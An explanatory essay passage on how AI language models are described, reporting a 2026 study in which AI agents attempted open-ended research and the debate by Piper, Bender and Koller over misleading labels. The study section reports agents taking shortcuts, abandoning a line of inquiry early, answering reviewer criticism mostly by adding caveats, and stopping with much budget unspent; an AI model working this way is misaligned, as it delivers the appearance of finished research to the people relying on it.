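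Research without a proof checker went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model credit, plus more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. They gave one result 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

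The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was poor. One had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After a few signals inside the model failed, the agent concluded that no useful signal existed, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as human reviewers, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

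Kirgis and colleagues also asked collaborators for predictions before the experiment. Most expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did. Nine of eleven also expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents resolved every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and both had their own answers to the questions. A partial repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but the researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra. Still, the contrast with mathematics is suggestive, because developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or working code, but not for recognising that a research idea is weak. A description that includes post-training gives some reason to expect this pattern, while "next-token predictor"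 alone does not.

### What people do with the descriptions

Kelsey Piper, who objected that "next-token predictor" ignores post-training, worries mainly about the phrase's effect on readers. In The Argument, she calls it "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are seldom technically false but still mislead. People who hear that a chatbot only guesses words may conclude that it can't affect their jobs or act against anyone's interests. Piper thinks AI's opponents need an accurate picture as much as its admirers do, because they can't effectively resist something they misunderstand. She adds that people can accept her point without accepting any particular forecast about employment.

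The opposite worry is that flattering descriptions lead people to trust systems too much. Bender and Koller complained in 2020 that careless academic language was feeding exaggerated claims in the press. One of their examples was a business website's claim that BERT helped Google's algorithms "better understand how human beings communicate". Readers might expect a search engine to understand what they mean when it has only become better at matching their words.

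Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the complaint to the field's name. Companies use "AI" for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate and match faces. She argues that the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly, although each program is a separate system built for a purpose. This is a useful warning to an official who hears that "AI" has solved protein folding and infers that a product called AI can assess benefit claims. Her argument fits current language models less well, because one model can translate, write code and play a passable game of chess.

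Either kind of description can lead to a bad decision. A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have avoided radiology, a field that is still hiring. An employer who heard only that chatbots guess words might not have planned for software that now writes programs. One of Piper's readers called Claude Code "shockingly good" but still doubted that anyone should give it a credit card and let it book a trip.

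One of the research agents repaired four rented machines that kept crashing, a job that someone expecting a word-guessing program would not have trusted it to do. The same agent stopped with 59 percent of its budget unspent and a "weak reject" from its own reviewer. Anyone who had followed Piper's advice to expect what a very smart and motivated person would do would not have expected it to stop there.
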